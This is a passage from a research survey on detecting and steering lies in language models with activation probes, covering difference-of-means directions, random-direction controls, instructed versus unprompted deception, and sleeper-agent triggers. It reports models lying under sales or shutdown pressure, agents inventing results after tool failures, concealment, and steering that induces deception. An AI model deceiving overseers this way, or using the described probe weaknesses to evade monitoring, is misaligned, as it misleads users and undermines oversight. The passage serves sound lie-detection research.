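In a knowledge report, the user shows the model a four-option question on a hazardous subject and tells it to say only whether it knows the answer. The benchmark has already established which of these questions the model can answer. In 190 cases, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied with exactly "I do not know the answer." It was lying in 78 of them and honest in the other 112.

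### How much a denial gives away

Most scores on the full set of knowledge reports are poor evidence that a probe detects lying. Llama told 139 lies there, and 125 of them deny knowing the answer. Of its 2,000 honest replies, only 135 do. A rule that flags every denial therefore has a recall of 0.899 and a false-positive rate of 0.068. For a detector that only answers yes or no, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is

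$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}{2}$$

which comes to 0.916. The rule never looks at an activation and can't tell a lie from an honest denial.

Random directions can separate the replies just as well. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions at the model's middle layer, and the top 2.5% had AUROCs above 0.926. As with the sleeper agents, replies that deny knowledge and replies that claim it are evidently so far apart in the activations that many random directions separate them.

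### Directions built from roles

Most of the directions under test extend Mahadik and Skapars's role-play method, which subtracts the average activation for honest roles from the average for deceptive ones:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} v_p - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} v_p$$

Here $D$ is the set of deceptive roles, $H$ is the set of honest ones, and $v_p$ is the model's average activation while it plays role $p$. The labels come from the roles, so nobody has to label individual replies as lies.

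For each role, the model answered the same 30 questions, all asking for workplace advice, under five versions of the role's system prompt. Another model graded how clearly each response fitted the role, and the researchers kept only the 3,599 of 5,250 responses that received the top grade. Some roles had far more responses left than others, but each role counts equally in the average.

The direction derived from the original eight deceptive roles did badly on the knowledge reports, with an AUROC of 0.148 at layer 20 and 0.593 at the middle layer. These roles, such as the gatekeeper and the spin doctor, deceive by controlling what they disclose, and none of them pretends not to know something.

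Al Zami and colleagues therefore added four roles that deny knowledge they have, including a "feigned novice" and an "amnesiac witness". They also added three honest roles that admit ignorance and three that know the answer and give it. The direction derived from the widened set of 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles scored 0.912 on the knowledge reports. The average score over Llama's five datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.899, and about two thirds of this gain came from the knowledge reports.

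The new roles don't balance the wording, though, because all four deceptive ones deny knowledge but only three of the six honest ones do. If the roles behave as described, a direction built from these ten alone keeps half of the average difference between denying and claiming knowledge. This would explain why, at the cutoff set from ordinary instructions, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

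It isn't clear that the new roles needed to be about knowledge. As a control, the researchers drew 35 roles at random from a published collection of 274 and divided them into groups of the same sizes as the designed ones. About one in six of these random widenings raised the five-dataset average by at least as much as the designed widening did. The designed roles did matter for the level of performance, though. The direction widened with them scored 0.899, well above the 0.814 that marked the top 2.5% of directions from random roles.

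Another comparison raises doubts about whether the direction depends on deception. The researchers built a direction from five sycophantic roles, such as a flatterer and a yes man, minus five blunt ones, such as a critic and a skeptic. None of the ten is deceptive. On the Llama datasets other than the knowledge reports, plus a set of instruction pairs, this direction averaged 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the widened direction. Perhaps both directions respond to a manner that is common in the benchmark's lies, such as eagerness to please or persuade. On the knowledge reports, where most lies are flat denials, the sycophancy direction scored 0.167.

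The widened direction also ranked lies well on Gemma, with an average AUROC of 0.900, and moderately well on Mistral, with 0.762. It failed on Qwen, averaging 0.441 and scoring 0.187 on the knowledge reports. Only 28% of Qwen's responses had stayed fully in role, so the researchers rewrote the prompts and raised this to 69%. The direction still did worse than logistic-regression probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others (0.469 against 0.559), and the failure remains unexplained.

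### Holding the words fixed

When every reply is the same sentence, a probe that detects only denials can't rank lies above honest answers. The table shows how well each probe does in this case. The "original" direction comes from the first 15 roles, "denial" from the ten new ones, and "widened" from both sets together. The logistic-regression probe was trained on instruction pairs. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

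| Model | Lies / honest | Original | Denial | Widened | Logistic regression | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

A score of 0.721 should be compared with the range for random directions as well as with 0.5, because random directions on Llama reached 0.733. With 78 lies and 112 honest replies, scores unrelated to the labels would exceed about 0.58 only 2.5% of the time. The two groups of activations therefore differ along many directions, even though the words are identical. This difference likely comes from the questions, because the lies and the honest denials answer different ones and attention can carry information about the question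 into the reply.

On Llama, all three role directions score within the random range. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that these directions respond more to the wording of a denial than to whether it is a lie. But the comparison is demanding. If the gaps along random directions follow a bell curve, a score of 0.721 is higher than the scores of about 97% of random directions. When the researchers rebuilt the widened direction from 150 questions instead of 30, it scored 0.739, just above the range. A weak signal about lying could therefore be present.

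Mistral, which has the most examples, is the exception. The original direction scored 0.784 on it, clearly above the random range, although the roles used to derive that direction never feign ignorance. Differences between the questions could explain this score, but wording can't. The Gemma result is close to uninformative because it rests on 34 lies and the replies match only in their opening sentence.

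### A direction for what the model knows

A model's denial that it knows an answer is a lie only if the model does know it, so Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They used 60 general questions that a 70-billion-parameter model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can answer because they concern private, unrecorded details of real places. Claude Opus wrote both sets. After each question, the researchers inserted a denial as the model's reply, once as "I do not know the answer." and once in slightly different wording, which gave 240 activations.

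The direction is the average activation after the answerable questions minus the average after the unanswerable ones. A denial is false when the model knows the answer, so the answerable questions form the deceptive class. Every question has the same two replies and the same instructions, so both cancel exactly. The usual instruction pairs instead hold the fact constant and vary the instruction.

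The subtraction also keeps every other difference between the two sets of questions. A classifier that used only the text of the questions told the sets apart 95% of the time. On a second set of more closely matched pairs, its accuracy was still 86%. The direction derived from the second set had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first direction and performed almost identically. This makes it unlikely that the topics of the first 120 questions explain the result, but the direction could still reflect a feature of the text that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

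On replies with identical words, the knowledge direction did better than the role directions in three of the four models:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Mistral result is the strongest, with 494 lies and a score above the random range at all 16 depths the researchers tried. On Llama, the direction scored above the random range at 15 of 16 depths, and the lower end of its 95% interval at the middle layer (0.728 to 0.852) just touches that range. On Qwen, the interval (0.545 to 0.655) extends well into the random range.

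The knowledge direction's advantage over probes trained on ordinary data is less consistent. On Llama, the logistic-regression probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.779, and its difference from the knowledge direction, 0.014, is within the margin of error. On Mistral, the knowledge direction scored 0.073 higher. When the researchers included all of Llama's denials, regardless of wording, the knowledge direction scored 0.728, just above the top of the random range at 0.726.

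These results are consistent with a direction that represents what the model knows, but they don't establish that it does. The direction can't be responding only to whether anyone could know the answer, because every question in the knowledge reports has one. But it might be responding to how familiar or difficult a question looks. One could test this by teaching the model some of the answers it lacks and scoring the same denials again, which would keep both the question and the wording fixed.

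### Where the knowledge direction fails

The researchers built the direction with the benchmark's own question template and one of its exact denial sentences, which may be a weakness. A version without the template did just as well on the identical replies, scoring 0.794 on Llama and 0.837 on Mistral. But on a wider range of Mistral's lies, removing the template lowered the average score from 0.799 to 0.614. Much of the direction's apparent success outside the identical replies may therefore depend on the benchmark's wording.

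The benchmark's gender-secret models provide a separate test, because their lies and honest replies are both denials. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the knowledge direction in the fine-tuned Llama, where it scored 0.861, above the random range, which ended at 0.824. When they ran the same transcripts through the original Llama, which never learned the secret, the score fell to 0.629. The fine-tuned model's activations therefore contain something that the text alone does not. But the lies and honest replies differ in topic, and the same test on Mistral gave 0.440.

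That control is worth copying because it changes how to interpret the results from two other fine-tuned Llama models, which answer wrongly after a trigger phrase. The knowledge direction scored 0.943 and 0.940 on these models, both higher than 0.861, but it also scored 0.937 with the original Llama on both sets of transcripts. Since the original model had no such training, the trigger phrase in the text was probably enough to separate the classes.

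The direction can fail badly outside questions about knowledge. It scored 0.277 for instructed deception on Gemma, and 0.206 and 0.239 on two models from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition. Across the eight competition datasets the researchers could use, the sum of the knowledge direction and the widened role direction averaged 0.657, which would have ranked 16th of 30 entries. The role direction alone averaged 0.705, and a logistic-regression probe from instruction pairs averaged 0.784.

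### Why add the two directions

A simplified example shows why neither direction alone is enough for the knowledge reports. The first coordinate is 1 if the model knows the answer, and the second is 1 if the reply denies knowledge.

| Reply | Activation | Score with (1,0) | Score with (0,1) | Score with (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: knows, denies it | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest claim: knows, says so | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
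| Honest denial: doesn't know, says so | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A pure knowledge direction, (1,0), can't separate lies from honest claims of knowledge, and a pure denial direction, (0,1), can't separate them from honest denials. Only the sum of the two directions, (1,1), scores lies higher than both kinds of honest statement.

A difference of means taken from the knowledge reports would get the weights wrong. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are denials, so the honest mean is about (0.93, 0.07). If every lie is a denial, subtracting that mean from (1,1) gives (0.07, 0.93), a direction that almost entirely reflects wording. An honest denial then scores 0.93 and a lie scores 1. The weights would be equal only if half of the honest examples were denials. Correcting the weights would improve AUROC on the full dataset only slightly, because AUROC there depends mostly on honest claims, which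 far outnumber honest denials.

The real knowledge direction is also impure, because part of it responds to denials. It scored 0.865 on all of Llama's knowledge reports, but 0.349 after the researchers removed that part. In the example, a pure knowledge direction would score about 0.53.

Adding the two directions raised the score on Llama's identical replies from 0.721 for the widened role direction to 0.787. It left the average over Llama's five datasets almost unchanged, at 0.906 against 0.899. At a cutoff that flags 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the sum actually did worse:

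| Share of lies caught | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened role direction | 47% | 14% | 43% | 2% |
| Knowledge direction | 21% | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| Sum of the two | 38% | 23% | 30% | 3% |

The sum caught more lies than the role direction on Mistral but fewer on Llama and Gemma, and no detector in the study beat the 47%. Separating lies from honest denials in the same words is a useful diagnostic, but it has not yet produced a better lie detector.

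### Steering with the two directions

Al Zami and colleagues also tested whether the role direction changes Llama's behaviour. They used the 27 AI Liar scenarios, in which the model has an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it, and added the direction at every token, scaled to 30% of the activation's length. The average disclosure score (1 means the model revealed the fact, 0 means it hid it) fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding two random directions of the same length instead gave scores of 0.48 and 0.52. Subtracting the role direction raised the score to 0.61, although the interval for this change starts at zero.

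The original direction, without the denial roles, also reduced disclosure to 0.20. The steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may work by making the model play a deceptive role. Each condition had one answer per scenario, and a single AI assistant graded the answers without being shown which condition each came from.

In a small steering run, subtracting the knowledge direction made Llama deny knowing answers that it still gave when asked for them. Denials rose from 5% to 70%, while random directions of the same size raised them by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and neither intervention affected general-knowledge questions. In this run, the direction affected what the model said it knew more than its ability to answer.

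### The same "Yes" in two transcripts

The FIBS dataset, which the research organisation FAR.AI released in October 2026 with *Telling FIBS*, applies the same idea to training data. Half of its 163,016 transcripts end in a falsehood, and 39,250 end in stock replies whose truth depends on the earlier conversation. A separate test used questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers gave the model a hint naming either that answer or a different one, and kept responses that followed the hint. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, and filled in "Yes" as its reply. This reply is true if the hint named the model's usual answer and a lie if it named a different one. On seven of the nine models, the largest probe, a small transformer, caught 53 to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest replies. Linear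 probes caught at most 42% of the lies when the transcript left out the model's reasoning. The honest and lying transcripts share the question and the final "Yes", but the model's earlier answers differ, so a probe could be detecting the wrong answer instead of the false "Yes".

FAR.AI's best-controlled test avoids this problem. The researchers trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers it has no such goal, so the same denial is true. Only one word of the system prompt differs between the two conditions. The transformer probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier customers. It also flagged only 2% of honest denials of other goals to enterprise customers, so it wasn't just detecting the word "enterprise". Linear probes also ranked the enterprise lies above those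 honest denials almost perfectly. However, none of these probes used a difference of means. As with the sleeper agents, the training may also have created an unusually clear separation between the two conditions.

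## Deception the model was not told to commit

A chatbot that misleads people in ordinary use usually does so without being told to. It might do this when it has to meet a sales target, for example, or report its own mistake. Most of the probes in the earlier sections, however, were derived from lies that models had been prompted or trained to tell.

Models vary a lot in how readily they lie without an instruction. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9% of the time when lying was merely useful and 88% of the time when the prompt told it to. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 53% and 86%. (The prompts with the instruction also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole difference.)

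### What an instruction adds to the direction

Suppose an instruction to deceive adds a vector $a_I$ to the activation, and lying adds another vector $a_L$. If the model lies at a rate $r_{\text{dec}}$ when told to deceive and $r_{\text{hon}}$ when told to be honest, the difference of means between the two instructions is

$$d = a_I + (r_{\text{dec}} - r_{\text{hon}})\,a_L$$

Every example in the deceptive class contains the instruction, so the difference in means includes $a_I$ at full strength, but it reflects lying only to the extent that the model follows the instruction.

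*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) measured these rates in a game where the model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and a rival asks for it. Llama-3.1-8B lied to the rival 69% of the time when told to deceive and 12% when told to be honest, so lying would have a weight of 0.57. With a much milder instruction, Gemma-2-9B lied only 4% of the time, and the direction would consist almost entirely of the instruction. With a firm instruction, Gemma always lied, which makes the weight 1. But every example with the instruction is then also a lie, so the data can't show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie.

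In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't state the bit, so none of the examples contained a lie. Logistic-regression probes still distinguished the two instructions. Their AUROCs were 0.989 to 1.000, but 0.66 to 0.95 on unfamiliar questions and wordings. A probe can therefore score highly on instruction pairs even when the data contains no lies.

The instruction component can make a probe look much better than it is. If the first coordinate in the earlier sarcasm example represents the instruction instead of falsehood, the same direction, (3,1), has an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.59 on unprompted ones, where the instruction is absent.

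In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that logistic-regression probes on Llama models were much worse at detecting lies the model had not been told to tell. They compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt. The probes scored the lie as more deceptive in 90 to 100% of pairs when the model had been told to lie, but in only 53 to 72% when it had lied without being told to. At the cutoff in use, the detector flagged 9% of these uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

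Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the unprompted lies are subtle. In one example, a religious leader asks whether donated shipments have been safe. The answers labeled truthful and deceptive both disclose, in nearly the same words, that explosives got through the checks, and the detector gives them the same score. If the labels are this doubtful, even a good probe would score close to chance.

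### Forty-eight scenarios under pressure

*Caught and Corrected*, a 2026 study by Glover at the company CapSen AI, uses training data with no instruction to lie. Its 48 scenarios fall into three families. In one, the model is selling a flawed product, such as a battery that loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. In another, it has to report on its own failure. In the third, an unwelcome finding, such as an error rate of 12% when anything above 5% means shutdown, threatens the model's continued use. Each scenario is a three-turn exchange in which the model learns the inconvenient fact and someone asks about it directly.

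Glover ran the scenarios on three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the answers with the facts and labelled them honest or deceptive. This left about 6,900 usable responses, or roughly 36 per scenario for each model. The direction is the mean activation of the deceptive answers minus that of the honest ones, taken over the answer tokens at one layer near the middle of the model.

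| Model | Layer | AUROC | AUROC corrected for length | Honest answers after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 88% |

Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as well on the same activations, so the detection result doesn't depend on the kind of probe. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99 on unambiguous answers.

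### What Glover's controls rule out

Glover ranked each deceptive answer only against honest answers from the same scenario. To see why this matters, suppose one scenario produces eight lies and two honest answers, all scoring 10, and another produces two lies and eight honest answers, all scoring 0. The scores depend only on the scenario, but pooling all 20 answers gives an AUROC of 0.80, while ranking within each scenario gives 0.50.

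Each scenario was scored with a direction derived from the other 47, so its own answers couldn't influence that direction. Other scenarios from the same family could still influence it, which makes this an easier test than a new kind of lie would be.

Ranking scores within each scenario protects the AUROC from differences between scenarios, but doesn't remove those differences from $d$. If the sales scenarios produced more lies than the others, sales talk would have more weight in the deceptive mean, and $d$ would partly reflect sales talk. This would raise or lower all the scores in a scenario by a similar amount, which would hardly affect the ranking there but could push the whole scenario past an alarm's cutoff.

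A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.59. If differences between prompts explained the main result, this probe should have done better. The evidence of deception seems to appear only once the model is answering.

We should expect this when the model picks its words partly at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that runs with the same text so far have identical internal states. If two runs from the same prompt end differently, one in a lie and the other in an honest answer, the difference must have started with a randomly chosen word. A probe on the prompt gives both runs the same score, so it can't predict which one will end in the lie.

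Deceptive and honest answers can also differ in length. Length alone distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68. When Glover removed the part of each probe score that length could predict, the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.04.

These controls don't keep the wording the same across honest and deceptive answers. An honest answer about the battery mentions the defect and a deceptive one praises the product, and the words in each affect the activations. Combining the probe with a separate text monitor raised the AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.99, so the two make somewhat different mistakes. But only a test like Al Zami and colleagues', in which lies and honest answers use the same words, would show how much the probe relies on wording.

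The study is also a company's account of its own method, and there seems to be no independent replication. The same language model labelled the training data and graded the steering experiments, so any bias it has could affect both.

### A direction for concealment

Glover also had the answers graded separately for concealment, falsehood and minimisation (making a problem sound smaller than it is). A direction derived from the concealment grades alone had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 1.00 with the deception direction. Glover concludes that the probe mainly detects concealment, because these models hide facts more often than they invent them.

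The high cosine similarity may reflect the data more than the models. If nearly every deceptive answer hides something and nearly every honest one doesn't, both directions come from almost the same two groups of answers, so they would be almost identical regardless of what distinguishes those groups inside the model.

Models also deceive in different ways. When asked about its error rate, Gemma 4B avoided giving a number, while Llama under pressure claimed 4.5% when the true rate was 12%. In Glover's breakdown, concealment contributes most to the direction in the larger Gemma models, and falsehood does in Llama.

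If the probe detects concealment, it will probably miss some openly stated falsehoods, and Glover reports such misses. It might also flag honest discretion. An assistant that says it can't share a customer's password is hiding something without deceiving anyone, so such answers would be a good test.

### Steering against an order to lie

Glover then reversed the direction to point towards honesty and added it to the residual stream while the model was answering. The prompts in this test also ordered the model to keep the problem hidden. Steering raised the share of honest answers from at most 7% to between 77 and 99%. Adding a one-sentence request for honesty to the prompt produced honest answers only 1 to 11% of the time.

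The direction can't simply represent an instruction to lie, since no such instruction appeared in the data that produced it. But the model can only be honest in this test by disobeying, so a vector that made it ignore instructions in general would also succeed. Glover could check this by adding a harmless instruction, such as "answer in French", and seeing whether the steered model still follows it.

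The vector might also push the model towards confession rather than accuracy. When steered, Gemma 4B said that the battery "doesn't hold up at all" and that the defect was "unfixable". Neither claim follows from a 40% loss of capacity, but the grader rated the answer 0% deceptive. Because every scenario contains a damaging fact, confession and honesty are hard to tell apart. Shkolnikov proposes comparing a model's tendency to deny something it did with its tendency to admit something it didn't do. A similar control here would remove the fault from each scenario and test whether the steered model invents one.

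Steering with the direction restored honesty at only 3 to 9 layers, depending on the model, although the direction detected deception at 17 to 60. In Gemma 4B, steering worked only in two narrow bands around layers 14 and 16. The best strength there was 1.2, and at 2.0 the model got stuck in a loop about needing to cover something up. Steering may not work at any setting, since in some other small models a deception direction detected lies but could not steer.

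### Instructed and unprompted lies in the same model

Glover didn't build a direction from instructed lies for comparison. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, built both kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Each prompt gives the model a role and a fact, and the user asks about that fact. In the instructed version, the system prompt tells the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information. In the unprompted version, the scenario gives the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard injured a worker, and reporting the injury would lead to heavy fines. The instructed answers were labelled according to the instruction, and GPT-4.1 mini labelled the unprompted ones.

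Over the response tokens at layer 35, the instructed and unprompted directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Luikham compares these with a chance value of 0.011, which is $1/\sqrt{8192}$, the typical size of the cosine between random vectors with 8,192 coordinates. This baseline is probably too low, because real activations vary mainly along far fewer dimensions. With 100 effective dimensions, chance would be about 0.1. Both cosines are well above that, although some of the overlap could come from wording that instructed and unprompted lies share.

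Luikham tested detection with logistic-regression probes, also at layer 35:

| Training lies | Test lies | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unprompted | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Unprompted | Unprompted | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Unprompted | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The probe trained on unprompted lies transferred better than the one trained on instructed lies, but part of the gap arises because instructed lies are easier to detect. The unprompted probe kept 98% of the balanced accuracy of a probe trained on the same kind of lie as the test, and the instructed probe kept 96%. The instructed probe's figure is also the best of several token combinations, and came from training on the last prompt token and applying the probe to the response.

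The asymmetry was larger at layers 20 and 25, where the instructed probe's balanced accuracy on unprompted lies was exactly 0.500, while the unprompted probe scored 0.870 and 0.820 on instructed lies. The 0.500 could be due to a misplaced cutoff rather than a failure in ranking.

The probe trained on instructed deception was also poor at telling kinds of unprompted deception apart. When Luikham trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, the one trained on instructed examples correctly classified 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions. The one trained on unprompted examples correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

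### Steering with both directions

Luikham steered with differences of means, scaled to the same length and added at layers 19 to 32. The directions in the table come from the last prompt token. GPT-4.1 mini scored deception from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the average score, and the last column gives the range for six random directions.

| Prompt | Change | Kind of deception | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Unprompted direction | Random |
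|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Subtract | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Incentive | Subtract | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Told to deceive | Subtract | Fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Told to deceive | Subtract | Omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |
| Incentive | Add | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Incentive | Add | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
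| Told to be honest | Add | Fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest | Add | Omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |

Both directions outperform the random ones in every row, and each affects prompts of the other kind. The instructed direction has the larger effect in six of the eight rows. In the other two, the unprompted direction is better at both suppressing and inducing omissions under an incentive.

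Llama rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham also looked at only the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of those answers honest, and subtracting the unprompted direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average. Almost any disturbance will turn some answers honest when researchers select only deceptive ones, so steering results on selected lies need a random-direction baseline.

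Random directions of the same length are still a weak control, because they disturb the model less than the deception directions do. Luikham measured this with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity was 4.8 without steering, 5.1 to 5.3 with random directions at the strength used in the table, and 7.3 to 9.1 with the deception directions.

The judge was reasonably reliable. Luikham also labelled 120 of the answers by hand, and agreed with the judge 85% of the time on whether an answer was a fabrication and 82% of the time on whether it was an omission. They agreed less often on heavily steered text.

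### The best tokens for detecting and for steering

Probes detected deception best on the response tokens, but the best steering directions came from the last prompt token. A probe trained and tested on that prompt token had an AUROC of only 0.604 for unprompted lies. Subtracting the unprompted direction derived from that token cut the omission score from 49.7 to 14.0. Subtracting the direction derived from the response tokens at the same strength raised the score to 55.2 and made the answers less coherent.

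These results are compatible because steering can amplify a small difference. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.604 means the class averages are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. That is too little to classify single answers, but averaging many examples can still give a usable direction. Luikham then scaled the direction to a fixed length, so the steering strength didn't depend on the size of the original difference.

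The response direction probably contains more of the answer's wording and style, and adding these at every token disrupts the text. For omission, adding the response direction raised perplexity to 64.5, compared with 8.5 for the prompt-token direction.

This seems to contradict Glover, who steered successfully with a direction from answer tokens. Steering strength may explain the difference. At half strength, Luikham's response direction did reduce omission, from 49.7 to 37.4, with almost no loss of coherence. Luikham also added the vector at 14 layers. Since the residual stream keeps what each layer adds, the total change could be much larger than from a single layer. Glover's steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths, which also suggests that strength matters.

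Neither study found much evidence of unprompted deception at the last prompt token, but the reasons may differ. Luikham's model always chose its most probable next word, so the prompt fully determined whether it would lie. Information about whether it would lie must have been present in some form, even though a linear probe on one token couldn't find it. In Glover's experiment, random word choices after the prompt may have determined whether the model lied.

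### What successful steering says about a detector

Subtracting a direction can make a model honest even if a probe using that direction detects dishonesty poorly. In the earlier example with denials, the first coordinate represented deception, the second represented the wording of a denial, and the difference of means was (1,3). Subtracting (1,3) from a lie at (1,0) gives (0,−3), which removes the deception completely. But a probe using the same direction scores an honest denial at 15 and a lie without a denial at 1. Steering works if the vector contains something that affects the behaviour, while detection also requires that the rest of the vector not outweigh that component.

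A good detector can also fail at steering. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, Gemma learned through rewards to tell allies the secret bit and to give rivals the wrong one. A logistic-regression probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. When an instruction made Gemma deceptive instead, the probe trained only on conversations with allies steered better, although it ranked the bit almost backwards with rivals. That probe probably tracked the answer Gemma was about to give, which matches the true bit only with allies.

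Experiments on other behaviours show the same split. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions. The direction that best separated the outcomes, a covariance-corrected difference of means, raised obedience to the system prompt only from 13% to 16%. An average of four logistic-regression directions raised it to 53%.

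Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. At the last prompt token, Luikham's instructed and unprompted directions were almost perpendicular at layer 35, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. If they were also almost perpendicular in the steered layers, two nearly unrelated vectors changed the same behaviour. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering with another honesty direction raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%.

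As in the backdoor experiments, a direction that changes a behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing that direction didn't fully erase the information about language.

Steering also does not show why the model lied. Shkolnikov argues that making answers more or less truthful establishes control over truthfulness, but not that the model had favoured a falsehood because it would mislead someone. Glover's scenarios also supply the role and the pressure, so the goal behind a lie may belong to the character the model is playing. This matters less to someone who only wants to detect lies, since the customer is misled either way. But a direction that represents playing a character with something to hide might not detect a lie that arises differently.

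Activations recorded before the lie would give more direct evidence that a detector has found an early sign of deception. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents based on Qwen3-14B that ran into obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agents sometimes invented results without being told to deceive. A detector that used only the steps before an agent either admitted the problem or began to deceive predicted which it would do with an AUROC of 0.894. Detectors applied to just the first step of each task had an average AUROC of 0.512, which rose to 0.800 after ten steps.

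The steering direction was the average of five differences in means, each computed within one type of task, which keeps differences between the types out of the direction. Steering only the runs that the detector had flagged turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs honest. But the detector was a neural network that compared whole sets of activations across all layers, so its accuracy does not measure how well the steering direction itself would detect deception.

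## Lying compared with being mistaken

In most datasets used to build deception probes, the deceptive answers are false and the honest ones are true. A probe built from such data may detect only that an answer is wrong, whether or not the model knows it is wrong. Monitors that read only text can also confuse mistakes with deception. In Lin and colleagues' work on sandbagging, a language model monitor tended to rate incorrect answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion.

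### What a third condition adds

A third set of examples can help, namely wrong answers from a model that doesn't know better. Suppose that giving a wrong answer adds a vector $w$ to the activation, and that knowing better adds another vector, $k$. Compared with a correct answer, a lie then adds $w + k$ and a mistake adds only $w$. The two possible differences of means are

$$\mu_{\text{lie}} - \mu_{\text{correct}} = w + k, \qquad \mu_{\text{lie}} - \mu_{\text{mistake}} = k$$

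If $w$ is perpendicular to $k$ and three times as long, this is the earlier example with mistakes in place of sarcasm, and an alarm set at the midpoint along $w + k$ flags every mistake. Using only mistakes as the honest class removes $w$ from the difference in means, but mixing mistakes with correct answers only shrinks $w$.

The cancellation works only if lies and mistakes are alike in every other way. This is hard to arrange, because a model can't both know and not know the answer to the same question. Researchers have to use different questions, as Al Zami and colleagues did with denials of knowledge, or different models.

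### A liar that doesn't know better

The main experiment in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) fine-tuned two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 117 and 345 million parameters. The facts were simple questions and answers, 25 for training and 20 held out. A sleeper agent learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and a separate model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers.

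| Condition | Trigger word | Answer | Score, 117M | Score, 345M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent, honest | No | Right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Sleeper agent, deceptive | Yes | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | No | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The score here is residual rank, which is not a difference of means. It treats the activations at one layer as a matrix with one row per token, computes the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent patterns), and takes the share of their total that lies outside the eight largest:

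$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}$$

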